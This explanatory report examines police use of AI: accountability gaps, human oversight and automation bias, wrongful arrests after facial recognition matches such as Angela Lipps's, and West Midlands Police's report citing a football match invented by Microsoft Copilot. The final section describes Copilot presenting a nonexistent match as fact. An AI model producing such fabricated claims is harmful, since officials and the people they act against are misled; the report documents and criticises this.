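# AI systems as police: who answers for them, whether people can supervise them, and why the law comes late

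## What it means for an AI system to do police work

Police forces in Britain, the United States and elsewhere use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for faces, read number plates, transcribe interviews, draft reports and sort telephone calls. Most of this software helps a human officer with one part of a job, but some does that part alone. Interest is also growing in AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and take actions themselves rather than only giving an answer. When any of these systems makes a mistake, somebody has to answer for it, and it matters whether a person could have caught the error and what law applied at the time.

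On an ordinary shift, a police officer notices that something is wrong, works out who is involved, questions people, writes down what happened, decides what to do and occasionally uses force. Machines now have some part in each of these tasks. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes how number-plate readers and video software that flags objects or activity help police notice things. Face search helps identify people by comparing one face with a collection of stored faces and returning those it scores as most similar. In several New Jersey towns, officers rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Chatbots that play invented characters talk to suspects online. Some police robots can deliver force, with a human operator at the controls.

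### Advice, approval and action

The same software can do a little or a lot of police work, depending on how a force uses it. The difference is how much a person does between the software's output and its effect on somebody.

At the lowest level, the AI system advises the police. For example, a detective runs a still from a shop's camera through a face search, which lists similar faces from police photographs. Under the British procedure set out in the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator then compares the pictures by eye, and an investigating officer weighs any match along with the other evidence.

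At the next level up, the machine decides and a person approves. "Decides" here means only that the machine produces a finished choice, which takes effect once someone agrees to it. Report-writing software is a common example. It selects the events and the wording, and the officer reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

At the highest level, the machine acts by itself. For example, a telephone system might send a caller with a noise complaint to another service without involving a dispatcher. In Arlington, Virginia, AI already filters 35% of non-emergency calls away from more urgent ones, according to the *AI in Law Enforcement Research Brief* (2025) from PORAC, a California police officers' association.

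Most current systems are advisory. The British government states that facial recognition "is not automated decision making" because an officer always decides what to do about a match, and AI companies describe their American products similarly.

Live facial recognition checks the face of everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist, the set of people whom police tell the system to look for. When the software finds no match, it deletes the face data automatically, and no officer hears about it. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. For nearly all of those people, the software alone determined that the police had no interest in them. This usually does the passer-by no harm, but it means nobody checks whether the software has missed someone on the watchlist. In tests by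 the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, the system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist, which leaves an 11% chance of missing them.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, worries about what he calls "agentic policing". He told Stateline that police will put footage and records into one AI system, ask it for the most likely suspect, and then "work backwards" to see whether the answer is accurate. A human would still make the arrest, but the investigation would start from the suspect the system suggested.

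### How widely police use AI

Figures on police use of AI depend heavily on whom one asks and what one counts. *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (National Policing Institute, 2026) reports that 83% of agencies at an April 2026 roundtable in San Francisco had formally deployed at least one AI tool, 61% had a person or committee in charge of AI governance, and 44% had given nobody any AI training. But only 13 agencies took part, and no whole number of agencies out of 13 gives 83% or 44%. The percentages fit 15, 11 and 8 out of 18, so they probably count individual attendees. The attendees were invited, mostly from the West Coast, to an event that Microsoft hosted and helped to fund, so they were probably keener on AI than American police in general.

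A 2025 University of Michigan survey of that state's sheriffs and police chiefs found much lower figures. WCMU (2025), a Michigan broadcaster, reported that 26% said their agency used automated number-plate readers, 10% facial recognition and 3% "AI or other predictive tools". Part of the gap between 3% and 83% comes from how AI is defined, because the survey counted plate readers and facial recognition separately even though they are also AI.

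Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a poll of 740 people who work in emergency communications. "Evaluating" may mean little more than watching a demonstration. The FBI more than doubled its number of AI uses in 2025, from 19 the year before, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Nine of the uses counted as high-impact, and the bureau had not yet finished the impact assessments they require.

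Britain keeps better records of face searches. According to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition by March 2026, and in 2024 police ran 252,798 searches on images from past incidents. By December 2025, the government put the number of such searches at over 25,000 a month.

AI tools appeal to police because they can save staff time and help catch suspects. About three quarters of American officers in one survey said that understaffing had delayed their backup in an emergency. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) cites this figure to explain the demand for tools that shorten paperwork. The British government estimates that software for blanking out parts of audio and video files could save the equivalent of 550 full-time staff a year if every force in England and Wales adopted it. AI can also help police make arrests. After a man followed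 a woman off a bus and attacked her, South Wales Police ran a face search on images from the bus and other cameras, and had him in custody within 48 hours. He is now serving a life sentence.

### How a face search and a language model work

A face search first finds the face in a picture and turns its features into a list of numbers. The software compares that list with the lists for stored faces and gives each pair a similarity score. Police or their suppliers set a threshold, the score above which the search reports a possible match. Thresholds run from 0 to 1, and some British live systems use 0.6. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also flags more strangers who resemble them, and raising it does the reverse.

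A facial recognition score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly scored one stranger in a million above the threshold, a search of Britain's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, would produce about 16 false matches. Blurred or partly hidden faces make errors more likely.

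Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a vast amount of writing to predict what comes next in a text. The model calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a police report, the software feeds in the transcript of an officer's body-camera audio, and the model turns it into a formal narrative. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, Ferguson describes this as predictive text used in criminal prosecutions.

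The transcript steers the prediction, but no step in the procedure checks the finished sentence against what happened in the street. A language model can therefore hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact, and the statement reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. Policing Project's *Police disclosure of AI*, which accompanies a model law on the subject, warns that a hallucination in an official report could have devastating consequences. It also describes an older and simpler kind of error, in which cameras have misread number plates and officers have then arrested the wrong person.

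### How officers answer for what they do

CENTRIC, a British research centre, defines accountability in its *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) as an organisation acknowledging that it must meet people's legitimate expectations and accepting the consequences, legal or otherwise, when it fails. Several institutions enforce this for the police, and all of them developed with human officers in mind.

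The law gives officers the power of arrest and attaches conditions to it. After a live facial recognition alert in England and Wales, the officer must form reasonable grounds for thinking that the person flagged committed an offence and that an arrest is justified. The rule is written for someone who holds a belief, has reasons for it and can state them later. Software can give an officer reason to look closer, but it holds no office and has no grounds of its own to state. Public law similarly requires anyone making an official decision to be able to show that only relevant factors counted. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discussed how AI makes this difficult in a 2025 paper. As the law firm Wiggin summarises the point, if nobody can find out which factors went into an AI system's decision, nobody can know whether any were irrelevant.

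Officers also answer to their superiors. A sergeant can ask a constable why she stopped someone, send her for retraining or start disciplinary proceedings, and a constable who wants to keep her job has reason to be careful. These methods don't work on software. A chief can switch a system off, but the engineers who could explain a fault often work for a supplier, outside the chain of command. Most chiefs can't turn to their own staff either, because most American departments lack the expertise to judge whether such tools are reliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

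Britain makes chief officers responsible for their forces' use of AI. In the factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the government states that chief officers decide when and how their forces use it. PoliceAI, the national centre that the government launched in June 2026, tests tools but makes no ethical or operational decisions about them. This rule is clear and works for tools that the chief knows about, but one participant in the San Francisco roundtable said that officers were already using AI, perhaps without anybody's approval. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026) looked for official American guidance on the practice and found no statewide or federal rule for police. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, dated June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage on malware.

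Courts can deter police misconduct by excluding unlawfully obtained evidence, which denies officers what they sought, and by awarding damages to the person wronged. Both remedies deter because people anticipate them, but an AI system loses nothing when a prosecution collapses and has no money to pay damages. A defence lawyer can also cross-examine an officer, but with software must rely on logs and expert witnesses.

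A claimant also cannot sue the AI system itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, bases its analysis of AI harms on the premise that AI is not a legal person, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains. The Law Commission saw a possible gap here, in which an autonomous system does harm and "no natural or legal person is liable", as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The Commission discussed giving AI systems legal personality as one "perhaps radical" way to fill the gap, without recommending it. According to Legal Futures, a legal news site, the Commission's paper says the law would still need some way to punish a system that committed a crime. The gap is smaller for most police AI today, because an officer made the arrest and the claimant can sue the officer or the force. It widens as the machine does more, and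 as officers can more plausibly argue that relying on it was reasonable.

Inspectorates and complaints bodies reconstruct events. Investigators interview the officer, read the notes and judge whether the conduct fell short. This assumes there is an individual whose conduct they can judge. A flaw in an algorithm may be nobody's misconduct, and it recurs in every force that runs the same product. Inspecting the whole practice suits this problem better, and the Home Secretary has asked the police inspectorate to do that. The request followed tests which found that the national database's face search was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced that the department would also create a watchdog able to seek a court injunction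 against a force that breaks the rules.

Elected officials are probably best placed to deal with police AI, because they control the money. At least 30 American cities have ended or cancelled contracts for number-plate readers since early 2025, according to a count NPR published in February 2026. Politicians need to know which AI tools the police use. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, in *New inquiry* (2026), invited evidence in November on how forces are adopting AI. The London Assembly, in *The future of policing with AI* (2026), announced that its Police and Crime Committee would put similar questions to experts. The British government has promised a public registry of police AI tools, but in June 2026 it was still working out what forces would have to disclose.

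### Keeping a person in charge

Because these institutions can hold only people to account, official guidance calls for human oversight of police AI. CENTRIC asks that a human make the final decision wherever police AI affects the public, that users assess its outputs critically, and that there be some way to stop it.

There are two common ways for people to supervise such a system. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves what the machine proposes, as when a draft report needs a signature. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a supervisor might watch an automated call filter. Watching is harder because the person has to spot one bad decision among many good ones, in time to stop it, with nothing to prompt a closer look.

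Either arrangement can weaken through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments, and it is one possible explanation for how police could arrest Angela Lipps on the basis of a face search. The National Policing Institute calls the human in the loop "a design question, not a policy declaration" because an agency has to settle where in the workflow the check happens, who is responsible when the output is wrong, and how the reviewer records the review. One roundtable participant described outputs that went unchecked although nobody had chosen to stop checking. Reports may also now arrive faster than supervisors can read them properly.

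Finding the error afterwards depends on an audit trail, a lasting record of what the machine produced and what people changed. Vendors advertise logs, but different logs record different things. Flock Safety, which runs a large American network of number-plate cameras, says that its permanent records help to expose improper searches. That is valuable because such searches do happen. In April 2026 a former California officer pleaded guilty to using number-plate cameras and police databases to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. But a list of who searched for what will not show which sentences of a police report came from a language model and which from the officer.

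The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law governing it. Cris Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a version of this claim in June 2026, telling Stateline that firms and agencies push technological evidence with a speed and "aggression" that make it hard for lawyers to keep up. At the time, at least two states, California and Utah, had recently enacted laws on AI-written police reports, and more than a dozen had laws on related tools such as facial recognition, drones and plate readers, but the United States had no consistent national framework. In Britain, 13 police forces had live facial recognition, but Parliament had not passed an act written for it.

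## Facial recognition matches treated as proof of identity

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she had never visited. Police got her name from a facial recognition search. Two police departments, a prosecutor and a judge then handled the case, but apparently nobody checked where she had been on the days of the crimes until her lawyer produced her bank records.

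### From a fake identity card to a jail cell

In late April and early May 2025, a woman with a fake military identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case. They ran the photograph from the fake card through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service that searches billions of pictures, many copied from the internet. It returned Angela Lipps as a possible match. West Fargo's police chief later described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI*.

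West Fargo police did not charge her, saying in a statement quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* that their detectives lacked the evidence to charge anyone. But they gave the match to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it.

Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. This mattered because the photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, as Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, explained in March 2026. If the fraudster had used a picture of Lipps, the software could have matched it correctly and still led police to the wrong woman. Public accounts don't make clear whose picture was on the card. Either way, a detective could have caught the mistake by asking West Fargo which image it had searched.

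A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and the photograph on her Tennessee driving licence, and decided she was a suspect. Jay Greenwood, the public defender who later represented her, told the Fargo radio station KFGO that the checking "kind of ended at that". Lipps says the woman in the video had a different build and different facial features and tattoos.

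Fargo police sent the case to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor, on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutor's office charged Lipps with four counts of theft and four of misusing personal information, and a judge issued a warrant and authorised extradition. These dates come from the police department's timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). Zibolski defended the arrest by saying that both the prosecutor and the judge had reviewed the case for probable cause, the level of evidence that American law requires for an arrest. But they depended on what the police gave them. The police affidavit rested on the face match, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The two officials' approvals did not make the match any stronger as evidence, and either of them could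 have asked for evidence that Lipps had been in North Dakota.

US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was babysitting. A court in Tennessee gave her a lawyer for the extradition, but she learned that she would have to go to North Dakota to fight the charges, according to a WDAY report reposted by an internet user called rainwall. She stayed in a Tennessee jail until October. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), citing her legal complaint, reports that for part of that time the courts there were dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter, so the face match may not account for every day she spent in jail in Tennessee. She arrived at the jail in Fargo on 30 October and could not pay the $100,000 bond.

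Fargo police say they did not know she was in custody until 5 December. But according to Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, an email shows that six Fargo detectives received notice of her arrest in July. Any of them could have arranged an interview almost five months earlier.

Her lawyer told the prosecutor on 12 December that there was evidence in her favour, and a detective and the prosecutor interviewed her a week later. Her bank records showed purchases in Tennessee at the times of the frauds. The police timeline lists her release on 23 December, but in most accounts the case ended on Christmas Eve. Counting from 14 July to 24 December, she spent 163 days in custody, 108 before she reached the Fargo jail and 55 after. Some reports round this up to six months. By the time she got out, she had lost her home and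 car.

### Why comparing the faces again added little

The number of false matches grows with the size of the collection, and Clearview's is far larger than Britain's police database. Assume one billion photographs, each of a different person, and the same error rate as in the British example, one stranger in a million. The expected number of false candidates is then:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 people

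A stricter threshold that let through one stranger in 100 million would still return ten false matches. Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Clear View of Police Using AI to Jail an Innocent Woman*. At that rate, searching 60 billion photographs would return 600 false matches, although some would probably show the same people.

Real error rates vary, and operators tend to see only a short list of people ranked by score. With a clear photograph, the right person will usually score higher than the lookalikes. But if the right person isn't in the collection, the system still ranks someone first, even though everyone on the list is innocent.

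Suppose that a search returns the culprit and ten lookalikes. If we ignore their order on the list, each of the 11 has a 9% chance of being the culprit. A detective examines one of them and decides that the faces look alike. Suppose that detectives say this about 95% of true matches and 2% of strangers chosen at random. For somebody who had come under suspicion for reasons unrelated to appearance, the detective's judgement would multiply the odds of guilt by 95/2, or 47.5, which would raise a 9% probability to 83%.

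But the software selected these ten strangers because they resemble the culprit, so the detective's comparison mostly repeats the software's test and adds little. If detectives would say "alike" about 80% of them, the same judgement multiplies the odds by only 95/80, or about 1.2, and the probability rises from 9% to 11%. These percentages are illustrative, though researchers have measured how well people compare faces.

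Bank records are independent of a face match because a purchase in Tennessee doesn't depend on what the customer looks like. They aren't conclusive, since someone else can use a person's card, and Fargo's detective and prosecutors concluded only that it was "not definitive" whether Lipps had been involved. But bank records can contradict a face match in a way another photograph of the same face can't, and police could have looked for them before asking for a warrant. Phone location data, fingerprints and DNA could also have contradicted the match. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA.

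### Fargo's apology, new policy and lawsuit

News reports differ on whether Fargo police apologised. On 24 March 2026 Zibolski told reporters that his department had made "a few" errors in the case, and apologised for any adverse effect on "trust in the community". He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, later told A&E Crime + Investigation that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", but that prosecutors might refile the charges. Eric Rice, one of Lipps's lawyers, says he has seen nothing in the file that connects her to the fraud.

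The department adopted its first formal policy on the technology the day after Zibolski's apology. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a match is only an investigative lead and cannot be the sole basis for an arrest or probable cause. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match. Officers should submit every available image of the suspect, and they may not use searches run by other local police departments. Their training should cover automation bias.

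These rules address the mistakes in the Lipps case fairly directly. But the policy lists a review of open social media accounts as one of the "additional means" by which officers can confirm who someone is, and that is what the Fargo detective did. Such a review is useful if the officer looks for evidence of where the person was, but much less so if the officer only compares faces. The policy also requires officers to record each search in a police report, but it doesn't mention the affidavit that a judge reads before issuing a warrant.

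Lipps filed a federal lawsuit on 15 September 2026 against the city and Lucas Heck, the detective who she says requested the warrant. She wants $10 million for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and says the city failed to train and supervise its officers in using face searches. She does not accuse Heck of running the search himself. By early December the city had denied all her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

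Neither Clearview nor the West Fargo police are defendants. Clearview says its software generates leads and "does not make identifications, draw conclusions or recommend arrests". American law also largely protects prosecutors and judges from lawsuits for damages over charging decisions and warrants. This leaves the detective and his employer to answer for a decision that several other people approved.

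The law professor Jeffrey Vagle opens his essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) with the Lipps case. He connects such arrests with agnotology (the study of how people create and maintain ignorance) and with "cognitive surrender", in which people let a machine's answer replace their own reasoning. He argues that an ordinary investigation would easily have shown that Lipps was in Tennessee, but that police put this laborious work aside in favour of quick advice from an "oracular computer program".

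The handling of the match in Fargo largely supports Vagle's argument. His objection that police don't know how the algorithm reached its conclusion is fair in general, but in this case the detectives didn't even know which photograph their colleagues had searched. He wrongly attributes the admission of errors and the apology to West Fargo police, when both came from Fargo's chief. The distinction matters for accountability because West Fargo had the same match and decided not to charge anyone.

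### Other wrongful arrests and the Detroit settlement

Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in April 2026, listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after a false face match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put the count at 15 by 10 June. The true number is probably higher. Wessler believes police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they used a face search, and defendants can't challenge a search they never hear of. The list also doesn't show how often searches go wrong, because that would require knowing how many searches American police run.

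The list is more useful for showing which checks police skipped. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. In Nijeer Parks's case, New Jersey police didn't wait for the results of fingerprint and DNA tests. Robert Dillon was arrested over an incident more than 300 miles from his home after police searched with a grainy image, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. Most of the people on the list are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old.

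In several cases the match came from outside the department that relied on it. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since taken up his case. When a match passes between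 organisations, the officer who acts on it may not know how reliable it is, or even that a machine produced it.

The best-known reform followed the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020. The city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). Under the settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-search lead and a witness's identification from a photo lineup. Indiana has enacted a similar protection.

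The rule targets lineups because they look like independent evidence but may not be. The software finds someone who resembles the culprit, police put that person's photograph among pictures of people who look less like the culprit, and the witness naturally picks the closest likeness. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way. Rice, Lipps's lawyer, criticises Fargo police for not showing witnesses a lineup of six photographs. This might have helped if the witnesses remembered details that the software had not used, such as the culprit's build. But a witness could also have picked Lipps because she resembled the culprit, as the software did, and the case against her would then have looked stronger.

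Courts are starting to decide when an officer must pay damages for relying on a false match. American officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found "good reason" to believe no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

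The ruling helps people in Lipps's position, but it came at an early stage, when a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing, and courts in North Dakota don't have to follow a trial judge in Kentucky. The ACLU's count appears to omit Osorio, since Kentucky is not among the ten states named in ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*. Including him would bring the total to at least 16.

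Cities have no qualified immunity, but a plaintiff suing one has to show that its own policies or poor training caused the harm. The ACLU (2024) made this argument in a brief against Woodbridge, the New Jersey township whose police arrested Parks. A written policy may help a city defend itself, but it also gives the plaintiff a standard to hold the officer to. Osorio's complaint relies on a Florence Police Department policy that, he says, already treated face matches only as leads.

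### The case for face search as a source of leads

Supporters of face search compare a match to an anonymous tip. The caller may be mistaken or malicious, but detectives routinely check such tips because one could solve the case. If police have a picture of an unknown attacker, even a list of ten people gives them somewhere to start, and they can rule out the innocent ones without arresting anybody. The South Wales case, in which police caught a violent attacker within 48 hours, shows how useful a good lead can be.

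Some uses of facial recognition also carry little risk of wrongful arrest. Fargo's policy allows searches to identify victims of human trafficking and child sexual abuse, and to identify the dead when other methods have failed. A complete ban would prevent these searches too. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have nonetheless banned police from using the technology, and Wessler wants a nationwide ban.

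West Fargo's conduct is some of the best evidence for the police position. Its detectives had the same match as Fargo's but charged no one because they judged the evidence insufficient. The false match did no harm until another department treated it as more than a lead. Wessler compares the technology's reliability to that of an anonymous tip, so his disagreement with the police is largely about whether officers will treat a match as one. He doubts they will, because of automation bias and because a wrong match will always be someone who looks like the suspect. If Osorio's account is right, the Florence case supports his doubts, since the detective's department had told its officers not to rely on a match alone. A rule that a judge can enforce before issuing a warrant would probably do more than a reminder to officers. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use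 of face matches in arrest warrants.

### Mobile Fortify and immigration stops

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and compare the pictures with government databases. These contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), which draws on Department of Homeland Security (DHS) records. If one comparison in 100 million gave a false match, a search of that many images would return 12 strangers on average. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*.

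Accounts differ on whether agents treat a match as a lead or as a final answer. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told lawmakers that an agent could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If agents do this, they go further than anything in the Lipps case, because the match would outweigh independent evidence that could correct it.

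DHS told *The Washington Post* that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight", with "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. Such limits protect people's data but don't necessarily mean that a second person checks whether a match is right. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, the department's own privacy analysis indicates that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens.

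In 2023 DHS adopted Directive 026-11, which required testing for bias and barred officers from taking enforcement action on a face match alone. Illinois argues that the department has since rolled back its internal safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Street scans also have weaker checks than ordinary criminal cases. A prosecutor and a judge at least saw the case against Lipps before marshals arrested her, whereas an immigration agent can detain someone on the spot.

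The most recent major ruling on these encounters concerns the stops themselves. In the *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026), dated 23 October, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong held that agents need reasonable suspicion about the particular person before detaining anyone for immigration purposes, and may not stop people just because they look Latino. The order covers Los Angeles and six surrounding counties, and the government has appealed, according to *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026). The Supreme Court suspended an earlier order in the same case in September 2025, so this one may not last.

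The requirement of suspicion limits Mobile Fortify indirectly. An agent who stops someone without a lawful reason can't justify the stop with a match obtained during it. But an agent can photograph a passer-by without stopping them, and a court would then have to decide whether the match alone amounts to reasonable suspicion. Someone the app misidentifies would also find it harder to get compensation than Lipps or Osorio. Most suits against local police rely on a civil rights statute that does not cover federal agents acting under federal law, so the claim would usually have to be against the United States government.

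## The football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police

When Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, visiting fans could not attend because a council safety group had advised against admitting them. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, relying partly on false claims about the fans. The force also told the group that Maccabi had played West Ham United in 2023, a match that never took place. That claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on a large language model, but the chief constable twice told Parliament that his force had not used AI to find it.

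### How the match got into a police report

Safety advisory groups bring together police, council officials and others to advise on the safety certificates that sports grounds need. For a large event, police commanders work at three levels. Gold sets the strategy, silver plans the tactics, and bronze runs one part of the operation.

Craig Guildford, then chief constable, traced the claim in a letter to MPs (Guildford, 2026). He wrote that the force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September 2025 to research when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom, and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted the match in his plan, and the intelligence manager mentioned it at a gold meeting on 17 September. Police then included it in their written report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group for its meeting on 24 October.

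The claim therefore circulated among police for seven weeks, and anyone who saw it could have checked it by ringing West Ham. An officer had already searched the police football intelligence system and found nothing about Maccabi playing in Britain. When the MP Paul Kohler asked why nobody had spoken to the Metropolitan Police, Guildford replied that the information was "irrelevant".

The force had specialists whose job was to validate intelligence. But Sir Andy Cooke, the head of the police inspectorate, found that some of the report's contents had bypassed them (*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, 2026). The bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

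### How much the invented match mattered

On 16 October the advisory group decided to exclude the fans, eight days before it considered the report that mentioned West Ham. Cooke reviewed recordings of the earlier police briefings and found none of the report's new errors in them. The invented match therefore almost certainly didn't persuade the group to impose the ban.

The invented match could have helped to keep the ban in place. After the Prime Minister and others criticised the decision, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", based on the written report, and the ban stood. But the sentence about West Ham gave only a date and a competition and described no trouble.

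Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report. All concerned Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and each made the disorder seem worse or the fans seem more dangerous. Here are four of them.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
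| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what people already believe, influenced both the recommendation and how strongly police argued for it. The force had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims. It had also consulted the local Jewish community too late, discarded the original notes of a call with Dutch police, and left sensitive intelligence in a report that later leaked. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

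The timing of the Copilot search also suggests that police weren't looking for an excuse to ban the fans. The force still planned to admit them in early September and changed its mind only after the call with Dutch police on 1 October. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara made this argument to MPs, according to the transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026). There was also a real risk of violence. The committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Even without the West Ham sentence, the force would very probably have recommended the same ban.

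Copilot's other contributions may have mattered more. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. A letter that the gold commander sent to the advisory group's chair on 10 October contained some AI-generated material. The committee didn't identify which statements came from Copilot. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when the group met on 16 October and decided on the ban, but Cooke thought that commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended it. AI may therefore have supplied some of the material that the police accepted because of confirmation bias.

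### What the chief constable told Parliament

Guildford first appeared before the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December 2025. He blamed the West Ham error on "social media scraping", according to the UK Parliament transcript. When Kohler suggested that officers had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all." He said the mistake had "no material impact" on the report.

On 6 January 2026 Guildford told the committee, "We do not use AI." He said that an officer had found nothing in the football system and had "basically googled" the answer. The chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, and Guildford said he had been told that it was just a Google search. O'Hara also told the MPs that the force had not used AI.

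Guildford says he learned of Copilot's role three days later, on 9 January. He wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. In a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January, Cooke revealed that someone from the force had told inspectors "in clear terms" that the false match came from Copilot.

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and his staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

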